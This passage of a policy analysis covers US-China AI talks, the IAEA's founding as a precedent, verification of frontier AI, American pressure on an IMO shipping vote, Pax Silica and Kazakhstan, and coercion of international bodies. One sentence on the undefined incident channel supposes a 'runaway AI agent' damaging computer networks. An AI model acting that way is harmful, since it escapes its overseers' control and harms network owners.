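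Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Their next meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may also have to settle the future of their tariff truce (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Putting the same officials in charge of tariffs and AI gives them more to bargain with, but a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks.

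### What the two governments put in writing

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Commitment in both written accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views, concern about Chinese misuse | Exchange of views, objection to American restrictions | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same | Yes |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" dialogue and incident channel | AI dialogue and incident channel | Yes |
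| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Bessent, in an interview) | Xi's call to keep AI under human control | None |

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the September texts together, and they are almost identical. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government expected it "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it AI throughout, and places the AI item seventh of eight.

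Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. The Soviet-American hotline of 1963 had a similar gap until 1971, when the two governments agreed in writing to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. An AI channel needs a definition even more, because a hostile government and a runaway AI agent can cause the same damage to a computer network, and the victim may not know which one caused it.

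The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. The day after it, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he said only that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The narrower rule would not affect air-defence systems, which already have automatic modes for threats that arrive too fast for a person to judge, but the broader one might.

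China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination so that AI "always remains under human control", but mentions no agreement on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but unless both governments publish a text, either can later deny or reinterpret the commitment.

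So far, the United States and China have agreed in writing on one principle about nuclear weapons, a series of meetings and a way to contact each other. None of these agreements limits AI models or lets anyone inspect them.

### How the superpowers founded the nuclear agency

Supporters of a bilateral bargain can point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United States and the Soviet Union helped found at the height of the Cold War. An earlier attempt had failed. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

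The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs banned and destroyed first and the controls agreed afterwards, and it wanted to keep its veto. Under Baruch's plan, inspectors would have stopped the Soviet bomb programme while the United States still had its weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

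President Dwight Eisenhower asked for much less in December 1953. He proposed that nuclear states contribute some of their uranium to an agency that would share it with other countries for peaceful purposes. The Soviet government again demanded a weapons ban first, but the United States went ahead and drafted a statute with seven friendly states. In 1955 the Soviet Union dropped its condition and entered the negotiations. A group of twelve states, now including the Soviet Union, India and Brazil, revised the draft in early 1956. That October, 81 states approved it unanimously on the day the Hungarian uprising began. The Soviet army soon crushed the uprising, but both superpowers still ratified the statute, which took effect on July 29, 1957.

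The Soviet Union gained a place on the agency's board and could present itself to poorer countries as a supplier of nuclear technology. The United States could promote its reactors abroad with some assurance that buyers wouldn't use them to make bombs. Neither country had to give up any weapons or open its weapons plants to inspectors.

This history only partly supports the claim that the two powers must agree first. The United States began with friendly states and left room for the Soviet Union, which chose to join. The statute required eighteen ratifications, including three from a list of five leading nuclear states, so the agency could have started without one of the superpowers. This was much like a coalition that starts before both powers agree, except that a superpower led it and nobody punished the states that stayed out.

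The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency left the choice of headquarters until last. The statute does not name a location, and the first General Conference chose Vienna in October 1957. American, Soviet, British and French forces had occupied Austria until 1955, when it declared itself permanently neutral. Vienna was therefore acceptable to both blocs, and neither had to send its delegates to an ally of the other. But the superpowers had already agreed on what the agency could do, so the neutral location helped them carry out their agreement but can't explain why they made it.

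The scope of inspections expanded slowly. The first rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors, and the Soviet Union sided with India in resisting stronger ones until about 1963. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the agency began checking all declared nuclear material in treaty members that had no nuclear weapons. In 1991 inspectors discovered how much of its weapons programme Iraq had hidden from them, and in 1997 the agency's board approved a protocol that gave them access to more sites in the states that accept it. Eisenhower's original idea of a shared uranium stock came to little, because suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly.

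### How far the comparison holds for AI

Parts of the comparison hold well. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are physical, expensive and hard to make, and Barnett notes that a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Two rivals that distrust each other again lead the field, and they might also share an interest in keeping dangerous technology from everyone else. Xi told Trump in September that they could work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*). An agreement to keep the most dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists would resemble the bargain of 1957.

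But the IAEA mainly inspects countries other than the ones that made the bargain. A body that limited frontier AI would have to inspect the United States and China themselves. Barnett cites a better precedent for this, the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear forces despite deep distrust. They signed the first in 1991, 45 years after Baruch's proposal, and sent their own inspectors instead of relying on a global organization. A durable AI bargain might similarly need a bilateral treaty for the two leaders, with a separate agency for everyone else.

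Barnett's system would ban large new training runs but let states keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous, so whichever country was ahead when the freeze began would stay ahead. The Baruch Plan had the same problem, and China might object as the Soviet Union did unless it got something in return, such as access to chips or to American models. The MIRI draft avoids one of Baruch's mistakes by giving both the United States and China a veto, though this makes the inspections weaker.

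AI models are also easy to copy. A state that hands over its plutonium no longer has it, but a company can copy a model in minutes and delete only the original. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an inexpensive disk, and calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Inspectors could therefore watch for forbidden training much more easily than they could find an existing forbidden model.

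### Why delay may make a bargain harder

Barnett's main argument is that by the time governments decide to restrain AI, they could be unable to do so. He lists fifteen ways in which they could lose the option, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The release of a catastrophically dangerous model is among the five, since published weights can't be recalled. The refusal of states to accept inspection is in the reversible group, as a government can change its mind about inspectors in a week.

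Better training methods are another nearly irreversible change. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the faster rate, it falls a hundredfold in less than fourteen months, which is shorter than many treaty negotiations. As it falls, dangerous training requires fewer chips, so inspectors would have more places to search.

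An agreement could also become harder to reach. A bargain between the two governments depends on them having most of the technology and on their allies following them. If more countries develop frontier AI, or fewer side with Washington or Beijing, the two would have to satisfy many more governments. A war between them would make even basic talks impossible.

This directly challenges Leicht's advice to prepare texts and wait for a crisis, because the crisis might itself be the release of a model that nobody can withdraw. However, Barnett gives no probabilities, and he concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. His paper therefore supports early preparation much better than it supports any particular deadline. He also accepts that leaders are unlikely to agree to intrusive checks today, so he recommends less demanding steps, such as tracking chips and exchanging information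 about the locations of large data centres. The new dialogue could take up the information exchange without a treaty.

Barnett's support for export controls may work against his other recommendations. He wants the controls to keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, where it is easier to monitor, but China is responding to American controls by building its own chip industry. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could buy under licence, and that he thought China's industry was many years behind. If that industry catches up, the controls will have helped to create the second supply chain that Barnett wants to avoid, and will have reduced the trust needed for a bargain.

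### The states outside the room

Other governments object that a deal between two powers would subject them to rules they had no part in writing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives them good reason to worry. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons and forbade the other members to acquire any, which India has always called discriminatory. A similar AI agreement could reserve the most capable models for American and Chinese companies and justify the restriction on safety grounds.

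They also have to consider what else the two governments are discussing. At the Shenzhen meeting where Xi raised AI, he also pressed Trump on Taiwan. According to Xinhua, Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. American governments have said this for decades, so his statement is not evidence of a trade. But Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and its people might reasonably fear any bargain that covers both AI and Taiwan.

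Supporters reply that the two powers can admit others after they reach a deal, and that a deal without universal membership is better than a universal body with no limits on frontier AI. The IAEA shows that states admitted to such a deal can have real influence. India and Brazil helped to revise its statute before the conference that approved it, and India won concessions on the agency's control over plutonium. The founders also reserved board seats for every region, as well as for the most advanced nuclear states. Governments that joined after 1957 had much less influence over the terms.

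Some other governments would have the leverage to join the negotiations. A limit on training requires a reliable count of new chips, and neither the United States nor China can produce one alone while the factories are in Taiwan and South Korea and the essential machines come from the Netherlands. Those three could ask for a role in writing the rules in exchange for their records. Most African and Latin American states have nothing comparable to offer, so they would depend on the two powers to let them in.

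## Whether economic threats change how states vote and what they join

The five views rest on different guesses about how governments react when a stronger state threatens their trade. The best recent evidence comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency in London that writes the rules for international shipping. In 2025 and 2026 the United States threatened governments that supported a climate plan there. The IMO's members have now put off a final decision on the plan twice.

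In *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, Zaritsky and Patrick (2026) describe the plan, called the Net-Zero Framework. Large ships, which produce 85 percent of the industry's emissions, would have to meet two clean-fuel standards that rise every year. A ship that missed the higher standard would pay a fixed fee into a fund run by the IMO, and a ship that also missed the lower one would pay more. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with their costs. Each of the IMO's 176 members has one vote, and no state has a veto. Because the plan would bind private companies worldwide, including American ones, it has more in common with a regulator of frontier AI than with the UN's scientific panel.

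### The shipping plan, from approval to adjournment

In April 2025 American diplomats walked out of the IMO talks on a shipping carbon tax and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any country that supported the plan. The members approved it anyway, by 63 votes to 16. Supporters included the EU's members, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, India, Japan and South Korea, and the opponents were oil producers, according to Schuler's *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (2025).

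The plan still needed a vote on adoption, which the IMO scheduled for October. ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session* (2025) explains that adoption required two-thirds of the voting states that belong to the relevant part of the IMO's pollution treaty. In April, 89 percent of those states had voted in favour, so opponents had to win over many governments in six months.

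On October 10, a week before the expected vote, the US secretaries of state, energy and transportation published a list of penalties they were considering for the plan's supporters. It included higher port fees, sanctions, investigations into anticompetitive practices, and a ban on supporters' ships entering American ports, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). The secretaries also mentioned stricter visa rules for ships' crews and sanctions on officials who sponsored climate policies. Schuler reports that the administration also threatened tariffs, especially against developing countries and those most vulnerable to climate change. On October 16, Trump wrote of the plan that the United States would "not adhere to it in any way, shape, or form".

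The members never voted on adoption. On October 17 Saudi Arabia called a vote on adjourning for a year, an idea Singapore had put forward. Fifty-seven states voted to adjourn, 49 voted against and 21 abstained. Adjournment needed only a majority of the votes cast, which was 54.

If five of the 57 states that voted to adjourn had voted against it, the motion would have failed by 52 votes to 54. It would also have failed if nine of the 21 abstainers had voted against it. So the United States and its partners didn't need to change many votes. But defeating the motion would not have saved the plan. With 106 states voting, adoption would have taken about 71 votes, and only 49 states voted against adjournment.

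### Which states changed sides

| States | April 2025, on approving the plan | October 2025, on adjourning |
|---|---|---|
| China, India, Panama | For the plan | For adjournment |
| Japan, Greece, Cyprus | For the plan | Abstained |
| Brazil, Denmark | For the plan | Against adjournment |
| Some Pacific island states | Abstained | Spoke in favour of the plan |
| Saudi Arabia and other oil producers | Against the plan | For adjournment |

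The six states in the first two rows are only the best-known cases. At least 14 of the 63 April supporters did not vote against adjournment in October, and the true number is higher if any states outside those 63 voted against it.

In a statement carried in India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*, researchers at University College London (UCL) said that countries' changed positions since April were evidence that American pressure had been effective. After another week of talks, they were more cautious, writing in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions* that American and Saudi pressure was central but the full explanation was "difficult to decompose". Many of the governments that had resisted adoption were already working on the plan's details again.

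The second statement is easier to defend. Between April and October the threats became much more specific, but the decision also became more serious, because adopting a draft commits a government to more than approving it. A government with doubts could have supported the draft in April and backed away in October without any threat. Seas At Risk's *A year’s delay for shipping’s decarbonisation* notes that states that voted to adjourn or abstained were not necessarily against the plan, and that some had doubts about procedure. American officials called the result a "HUGE win", but they would have claimed credit whether or not the threats had worked.

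Oil interests explain the opposition of Saudi Arabia, Russia and Venezuela well. They don't explain the switches, because oil's importance didn't change between April and October, and China, India, Japan and Greece all buy most of their oil abroad. But oil producers did lobby between the votes. Several Gulf states, Venezuela and Sierra Leone sent the IMO an analysis of the plan's effect on inflation, according to the American law firm King & Spalding. A government could have read it and sincerely changed its mind.

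Cost is a stronger alternative explanation. Ships' ordinary fuel oil cost $484 a ton in Singapore in September 2025, by S&P Global's figures, while sustainable methanol with the same energy content cost $1,897. Greece, Cyprus and Japan own many ships and would have faced the expense early. But their votes are hard to interpret, because countries with many ships also have the most to lose from American port fees. The highest American estimate of the plan's cost came too late to explain the October vote. Laura DiBella, chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, put the cost at $53 billion to $265 billion a year in November 2026, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026).

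Some of the governments that switched also had larger disputes with Washington to settle. India was trying to reduce American tariffs of 50 percent, and China was negotiating over tariffs and rare earths. They may have given way on shipping, which mattered less to them, without any American official having to mention it. Threats probably changed more than five votes, since so many supporters withdrew and the margin was so small, but nobody has shown that a threat changed any particular state's vote.

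### The second deferral

Support for the plan recovered at the committee's next regular session in 2026. *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*, the UCL group's summary of the session, counts 59 states that accepted the plan as the basis for further work. That reversed the October result by a similar margin. The reversal suggests that many governments had never turned against the plan. But accepting it as a basis for further work was not binding, so they could do so at little risk.

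The United States kept up the pressure as the next decision approached. In November, the penalties it had threatened the previous October were still an option, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026). American delegates said they could accept rules from 2029 with a single fuel standard, no carbon tax and no IMO-run fund. DiBella told the Financial Times that she had warned major flag states, where shipowners register their vessels, of consequences worth "billions of dollars" (MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026)). Large flag states then joined the opposition, as The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports.

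On December 4, 2026, the committee ended its meeting without voting on the plan, and members agreed on a three-page outline instead. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline weakens the original plan. It would replace the plan's two standards with one, which would split in two at an unspecified later date. It would also let companies invest in clean shipping projects and earn a return instead of paying into the fund, a proposal from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

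Most members, including the EU, China, Brazil and the small island states, still supported the original plan. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to write guidelines and carry out the rules later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a practical point, because the IMO has no ships or police and relies on flag states to enforce what it adopts. If the largest registries and the United States ignored the rules, shipowners who complied would be at a disadvantage.

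The members will meet for one day on April 8, 2027, and again in October. Any new rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. The United States has one vote out of 176, but it has helped delay the plan by at least two years and bring the text closer to its demands. It has not ended the plan, and members are still discussing a payment by polluting ships.

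### What studies of votes have found

Economists and political scientists have studied pressure on votes for decades, mostly by looking at foreign aid. Ten of the Security Council's fifteen seats rotate among states on two-year terms, and Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker used this rotation in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006). They found that American aid to a developing country rises by 59 percent when it takes a seat and drops back almost as soon as it leaves. Aid rises further in years when the Council deals with major crises. Long-standing friendship with Washington can't explain this, since they compared each country with itself. Their result shows how much the United States will pay for a vote, but it doesn't show that the money changes how the country votes.

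In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (2008), Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found that American aid made recipients vote with the United States more often. Grants and general budget support, which a government can spend fairly freely, had the clearest effect. They found no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors. Donors tend to help governments that already agree with them, and statistical methods can only partly correct for this.

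Trade also seems to affect how states vote. In *The Foreign Policy Consequences of Trade*, Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps (2013) found that the more an African or Latin American country traded with China between 1992 and 2006, the more closely its General Assembly votes on human rights matched China's. This could happen without any threats, because a government that depends on trade with China can anticipate which votes China would dislike.

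These studies measure average effects over many votes, most of which had minor consequences for the states voting, so they are weaker evidence about a single decision with large and lasting consequences. They may also understate the power of threats. Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that when a threat works, the target gives way before anyone imposes a penalty, so the most successful cases never appear in lists of sanctions.

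Two American threats show how much the number of targets matters. In November 1990, Yemen and Cuba were the only Security Council members to vote against authorizing force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that it would be the most expensive vote he ever cast, and the United States cut off about $70 million in aid to Yemen. In December 2017, Trump threatened to cut aid to any country that voted for a General Assembly resolution against his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The resolution passed by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions. Egypt, Jordan and other large recipients of American aid voted for it, and the United States made no general cut in aid to the 128.

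### Chinese pressure

China also uses trade to punish governments for positions they take in international bodies, but it usually gives another reason. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and China's ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. On May 18, the day before the World Health Assembly approved an international review, China announced duties of about 80 percent on Australian barley, which it described as a remedy for unfairly low prices. Restrictions on wine, coal and other goods followed. Australia did not withdraw its call, and its farmers sold much of their barley elsewhere. China dropped the duties on barley in 2023 and on wine in 2024.

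In 2021, Ukraine gave way to Chinese pressure and withdrew from a statement at the UN Human Rights Council, where it had joined more than 40 countries in asking China to let independent observers into Xinjiang. Western diplomats told the Associated Press that China had threatened to withhold at least 500,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. Ukraine had few other sources of vaccine and lost little by leaving the statement, so it was about as easy a target as China could have found. Australia, by contrast, was richer, had other customers and had taken its position in public.

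The best-known statistical study of Chinese economic punishment is *Paying a Visit* (2013), by Andreas Fuchs and Nils-Hendrik Klann. They examined exports to China from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008 and found that countries sold less to China after their top leaders received the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan religious leader. The effect appeared only after Hu Jintao came to power in 2002, and it disappeared within two years of a meeting. A government that knew the losses were temporary might decide it could bear them.

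The United States and China both threaten other countries' trade over their diplomatic decisions. The United States made its threats at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) publicly and before the vote, so governments could estimate what they stood to lose. China tends to penalize countries through customs problems or trade investigations, which leaves them less certain of what they might lose but lets both sides deny that there is a dispute.

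China can also apply pressure through critical minerals and access to its AI models. It used its hold on critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war that Trump began in 2025, according to Martina (2026), in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. Beijing is also considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading AI models, so a country whose public services run on Chinese models might not be able to get the next version.

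### Pax Silica and the draft letter

The United States founded Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains, with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The coalition's 25 signatories aim to coordinate export controls and depend less on adversaries for chips, minerals and AI models. They also get access to shared investments in AI projects. In June 2026, 35 countries, including the Pax Silica members, signed a looser text called the AI Opportunity Statement, which commits them to little more than a shared outlook.

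In a draft letter to those 35 countries, which Reuters saw in August, the State Department wrote that signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment that a state could not combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The draft did not mention China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways" and that it was hard to see how a trusted partner could also sign up for a competing Chinese initiative.

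The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when Washington planned to send it or whether officials might still change it. The Next Web described it as unsent in mid-August. It is unclear whether Washington sent it later.

The only penalty in the draft is exclusion from the American coalition. For a country that has gained nothing from Pax Silica so far, this is closer to ordinary bargaining than to coercion. A country already building data centres with licensed American chips has more to lose. It would reasonably wonder whether its licences depended on its membership, even if no American official had said so.

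### Kazakhstan in both groups

Kazakhstan is in this position. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. By October it was still the only state in both, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute.

A break with either the United States or China would badly hurt Kazakhstan's economy. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first opened late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. The government and an American developer, Firebird, plan a $10 billion site with 100,000 advanced chips in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. Google has agreed to run part of its cloud network from Astana, the capital. China supplies other parts of Kazakhstan's AI infrastructure and is a neighbour and major trading partner.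 Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government wants AI to become another export industry.

On September 7, Radio Azattyq's *Pax Silica или WAICO* reported that Kazakhstan was being asked to choose between the two, but it has not visibly done so. On October 2, Firebird's local company and two Kazakh telecommunications firms signed an initial agreement to build a data centre, so American business continued after the draft letter became public. In November, Kemelova's (2026) *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* still treated both partnerships as current.

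One possible sign of harm to Kazakhstan is that it was not among the ten countries that signed a further declaration in San Francisco in mid-November, on protecting sensitive AI technology from theft and misuse. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Most other members of Pax Silica, including some close American allies, did not sign either. But if the United States begins to share its best technology only with the signatories, it could leave Kazakhstan behind without expelling it from Pax Silica.

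Kazakhstan also has critical minerals that the United States wants in order to reduce China's hold on the supply, and the United States would lose some of them by punishing it. China has reasons to be patient too. President Tokayev stood at Xi's right in the group photograph at the Shanghai conference in July, only weeks after his government had joined the American coalition. WAICO membership is easier to combine with others because it requires little of its members. If WAICO adopted rules that conflicted with American export controls, Kazakhstan would find it much harder to stay in both WAICO and the American coalition.

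None of the other 24 signatories of Pax Silica had joined WAICO by October, but this is only weak evidence that American pressure worked. Most of them signed the declaration before WAICO had an agreement to join, and many are American allies that would probably have stayed out of a Chinese-led organization anyway. Kazakhstan's case shows that a state can resist pressure for at least a few months when the threat is vague and both the United States and China want something from that state.

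### States that can delay or choose

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that some middle powers can use their position between the United States and China to gain influence. These "technological swing states", as she calls them, have real technical capacity and useful links to both sides, and they avoid committing permanently to either. She describes what three of them have done.

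- **South Korea** delays. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but it relies on the United States for security and for chipmaking equipment. When Washington restricted chip technology for China in 2022 and 2023, South Korea obtained exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. In 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might cancel them.
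- **Singapore** picks partners by subject. It works with the United States, China and the EU on particular questions such as AI testing or cybersecurity. Its strengths are in data centres, rules and certification, which it can adapt more easily than South Korea can move a chip factory.
- **India** tries to change what the negotiations are about. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it shifted attention from the dangers of AI towards development and access for poorer countries.

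Tran argues that states trusted by both Washington and Beijing are more valuable because AI systems are hard to see inside. If the two powers can't check each other's models, both may come to rely on a third country's tests and certificates. This would help a global AI body, which could draw its inspectors and chairs from such states.

Her evidence is limited to three case studies. She does not claim that the governments planned these strategies, and she leaves a statistical test to later research. Events in 2026 suggest that the freedom to choose is shrinking. All three countries are in Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco declaration, and none has joined WAICO. American officials could withdraw South Korea's exemptions, which gave the country time but did not make it less exposed. Delay can also help the side applying pressure. Singapore may have been seeking a compromise when it suggested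 postponing the shipping vote, but Saudi Arabia used the idea to stop the adoption.

### How a threat can work without anyone carrying it out

A powerful state may be able to deter governments from joining a new AI body even if it can punish only some of them. Suppose 100 identical governments are deciding whether to join. Each gains 10 from joining and loses 40 if punished, and the coercing state can punish only ten members.

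If it picks its targets at random from among n members, and at least ten have joined, each member has a 10/n chance of punishment. The expected gain from joining is therefore

10 − 40 × (10/n) = 10 − 400/n.

| Number of members | Chance of punishment | Expected gain for each member |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | −30 |
| 20 | 50% | −10 |
| 40 | 25% | 0 |
| 50 | 20% | +2 |
| 100 | 10% | +6 |

A government benefits from joining only if more than 40 governments join. It will sign if it expects many members and stay away if it expects few, so either high or low membership can last once everyone expects it. This fits the two American threats well. Only one other government voted with Yemen in 1990, and Yemen lost its aid, while the 128 governments that defied Trump in 2017 were too many to punish.

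Now suppose the coercing state publishes a list of all 100 governments and announces that it will punish the ten highest-placed ones that join. The top ten are certain to lose 30 by joining, so they stay out. The next ten foresee this and realize that they would then be the highest-placed joiners, so they stay out too. The same reasoning applies all the way down the list, so nobody joins and the coercing state never has to punish anyone.

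With the list, a coercer able to punish only one government could deter all of them. The top government would stay out, which would make the second a certain target, so it would stay out too, and so on down the list. If the same coercer chose its target at random, it would deter no government that expected at least five members. Threats to a few well-chosen states can therefore have a wide effect. DiBella's warnings to the major flag states look like an attempt at this, though those states' votes also mattered in themselves because their registries cover so many ships. Kazakhstan would be at the top of any list that Washington drew up, because it is the only state in both AI groups.

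The result depends on strong assumptions. Every government has to believe that the coercing state will carry out its threat, even though this would hurt the state's own importers and companies. Each government also has to know its place on the list and trust the others to reason the same way. The result further assumes that governments decide separately, gain the same amount from joining and receive no compensation if punished. Real governments differ in all these respects. If ten governments near the top valued membership at more than 40, they would join anyway and use up the coercer's capacity, so everyone below them could join safely. A clever coercer would therefore put such governments at the bottom of the list.

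In the example, a secret ballot on a decision inside the body would prevent the coercing state from seeing who voted for a measure, so it couldn't punish them in any order. It could still threaten to punish ten members at random if the measure passed. With 100 members, each would then expect to lose 4, which is less than the 10 it would gain from the measure. Voting against the measure would protect a government only by helping to defeat it.

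With a secret ballot, citizens and parliaments couldn't check how their government had voted, and a government could promise its support to both sides. Diplomats also talk, so a coercing state might still guess correctly how a country voted. And a secret ballot can't protect the decision to join an organization, because governments sign and ratify treaties in public.

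## Whether outside pressure can disable the organization itself

A state that can't win a vote in an organization may still stop it from working. The state can withhold funding, push out the director, or scare banks and software companies out of serving the staff. Governments have tried all three against existing organizations, with very different results.

### Withholding money

Members of most UN bodies owe dues under a treaty, but nobody can force them to pay. The main penalty, under Article 19 of the UN Charter, is that a state loses its vote in the General Assembly once its unpaid dues equal what it owed for the previous two years. A large contributor can therefore keep its debt just under this limit, retain its vote and leave the UN short of cash for years.

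The United States must pay 22 percent of the UN's regular budget and China about 20 percent. At the end of 2025, members owed a record $1.57 billion, against a budget of $3.72 billion for the year. By early February 2026 the United States owed $2.19 billion, including its new bill for 2026, or about 95 percent of what all members owed. Guterres warned governments that the UN could run out of cash by July. The General Assembly had already cut the Secretariat's resources for 2026 by about 15 percent and its posts by almost 19 percent. The UN was still working in July, when it opened the Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva. But the scientific panel on AI depends partly on existing UN resources, so American arrears can weaken it even though the United States lost the vote on the panel's members.

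A member state can also use its unpaid dues to win concessions. In 1999 Congress offered to pay $926 million of what the United States owed if the UN met a list of conditions, and a year later the General Assembly lowered the American share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 percent.

Russia has also withheld dues to put pressure on an organization. In 2014 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly suspended the voting rights of its Russian members over the annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped paying its dues in 2017, which cost the organization about 7 percent of its budget. The assembly restored the rights in 2019, partly because of the lost money and partly because many delegates feared that Russians would lose access to the European Court of Human Rights. Russia then resumed paying. China has paid its UN dues in full but increasingly late, and its 2024 payment arrived only in November.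 Late payment also causes shortages, but there is no good evidence that China delays in order to extract anything.

A government can also stop funding an organization by leaving it. On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the United States out of 66 organizations, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. That number overstates how many memberships ended, because several entries, such as the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are offices that no state can leave separately. For UN entities, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. The list puts the IPCC outside the UN, although two UN agencies founded it. It leaves out the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO because Trump had already announced those departures in 2025. The United States stayed in the ITU, where it competes with China over technical standards.

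The damage from losing American funding depends mostly on how much an organization spends and how much of that the United States paid. The IPCC, which has a budget of about $9 million, has kept meeting. The WHO had a far larger American contribution to replace, and expected to lose almost a quarter of its workforce by mid-2026. Its other members still adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, while the United States was withdrawing.

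### Removing the director

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague and inspects chemical plants and weapons stores. In 2000 its members unanimously gave him a second term, due to end in 2005. By early 2002 the United States wanted him removed, and American officials accused him of bad management. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while the Bush administration was making its case for war.

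In March 2002 the United States tried to remove José Bustani, the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed on the executive council. It then asked for a special session of all members, which dismissed him on April 22 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions didn't count toward the result, so the motion passed with the support of fewer than half of the 98 states that took part. The United States paid 22 percent of the OPCW's budget, and the organization was already short of cash, so governments had reason to fear for its finances if he stayed.

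Bustani challenged his dismissal before the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal annulled the dismissal. It held that member states can't remove the head of an organization at will, because officials who can lose their jobs for displeasing a government aren't independent. It awarded him his salary for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages. He had not asked for his job back, which a successor had already held for a year. The ruling made such a dismissal more expensive, but it came too late to affect anything the OPCW did about Iraq.

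Bustani's removal did not disable the OPCW. In 2018 its members voted 82 to 24, over Russian objections, to let it name those who use chemical weapons. It is harder to know how often later directors avoided a quarrel with a large contributor because they remembered his removal.

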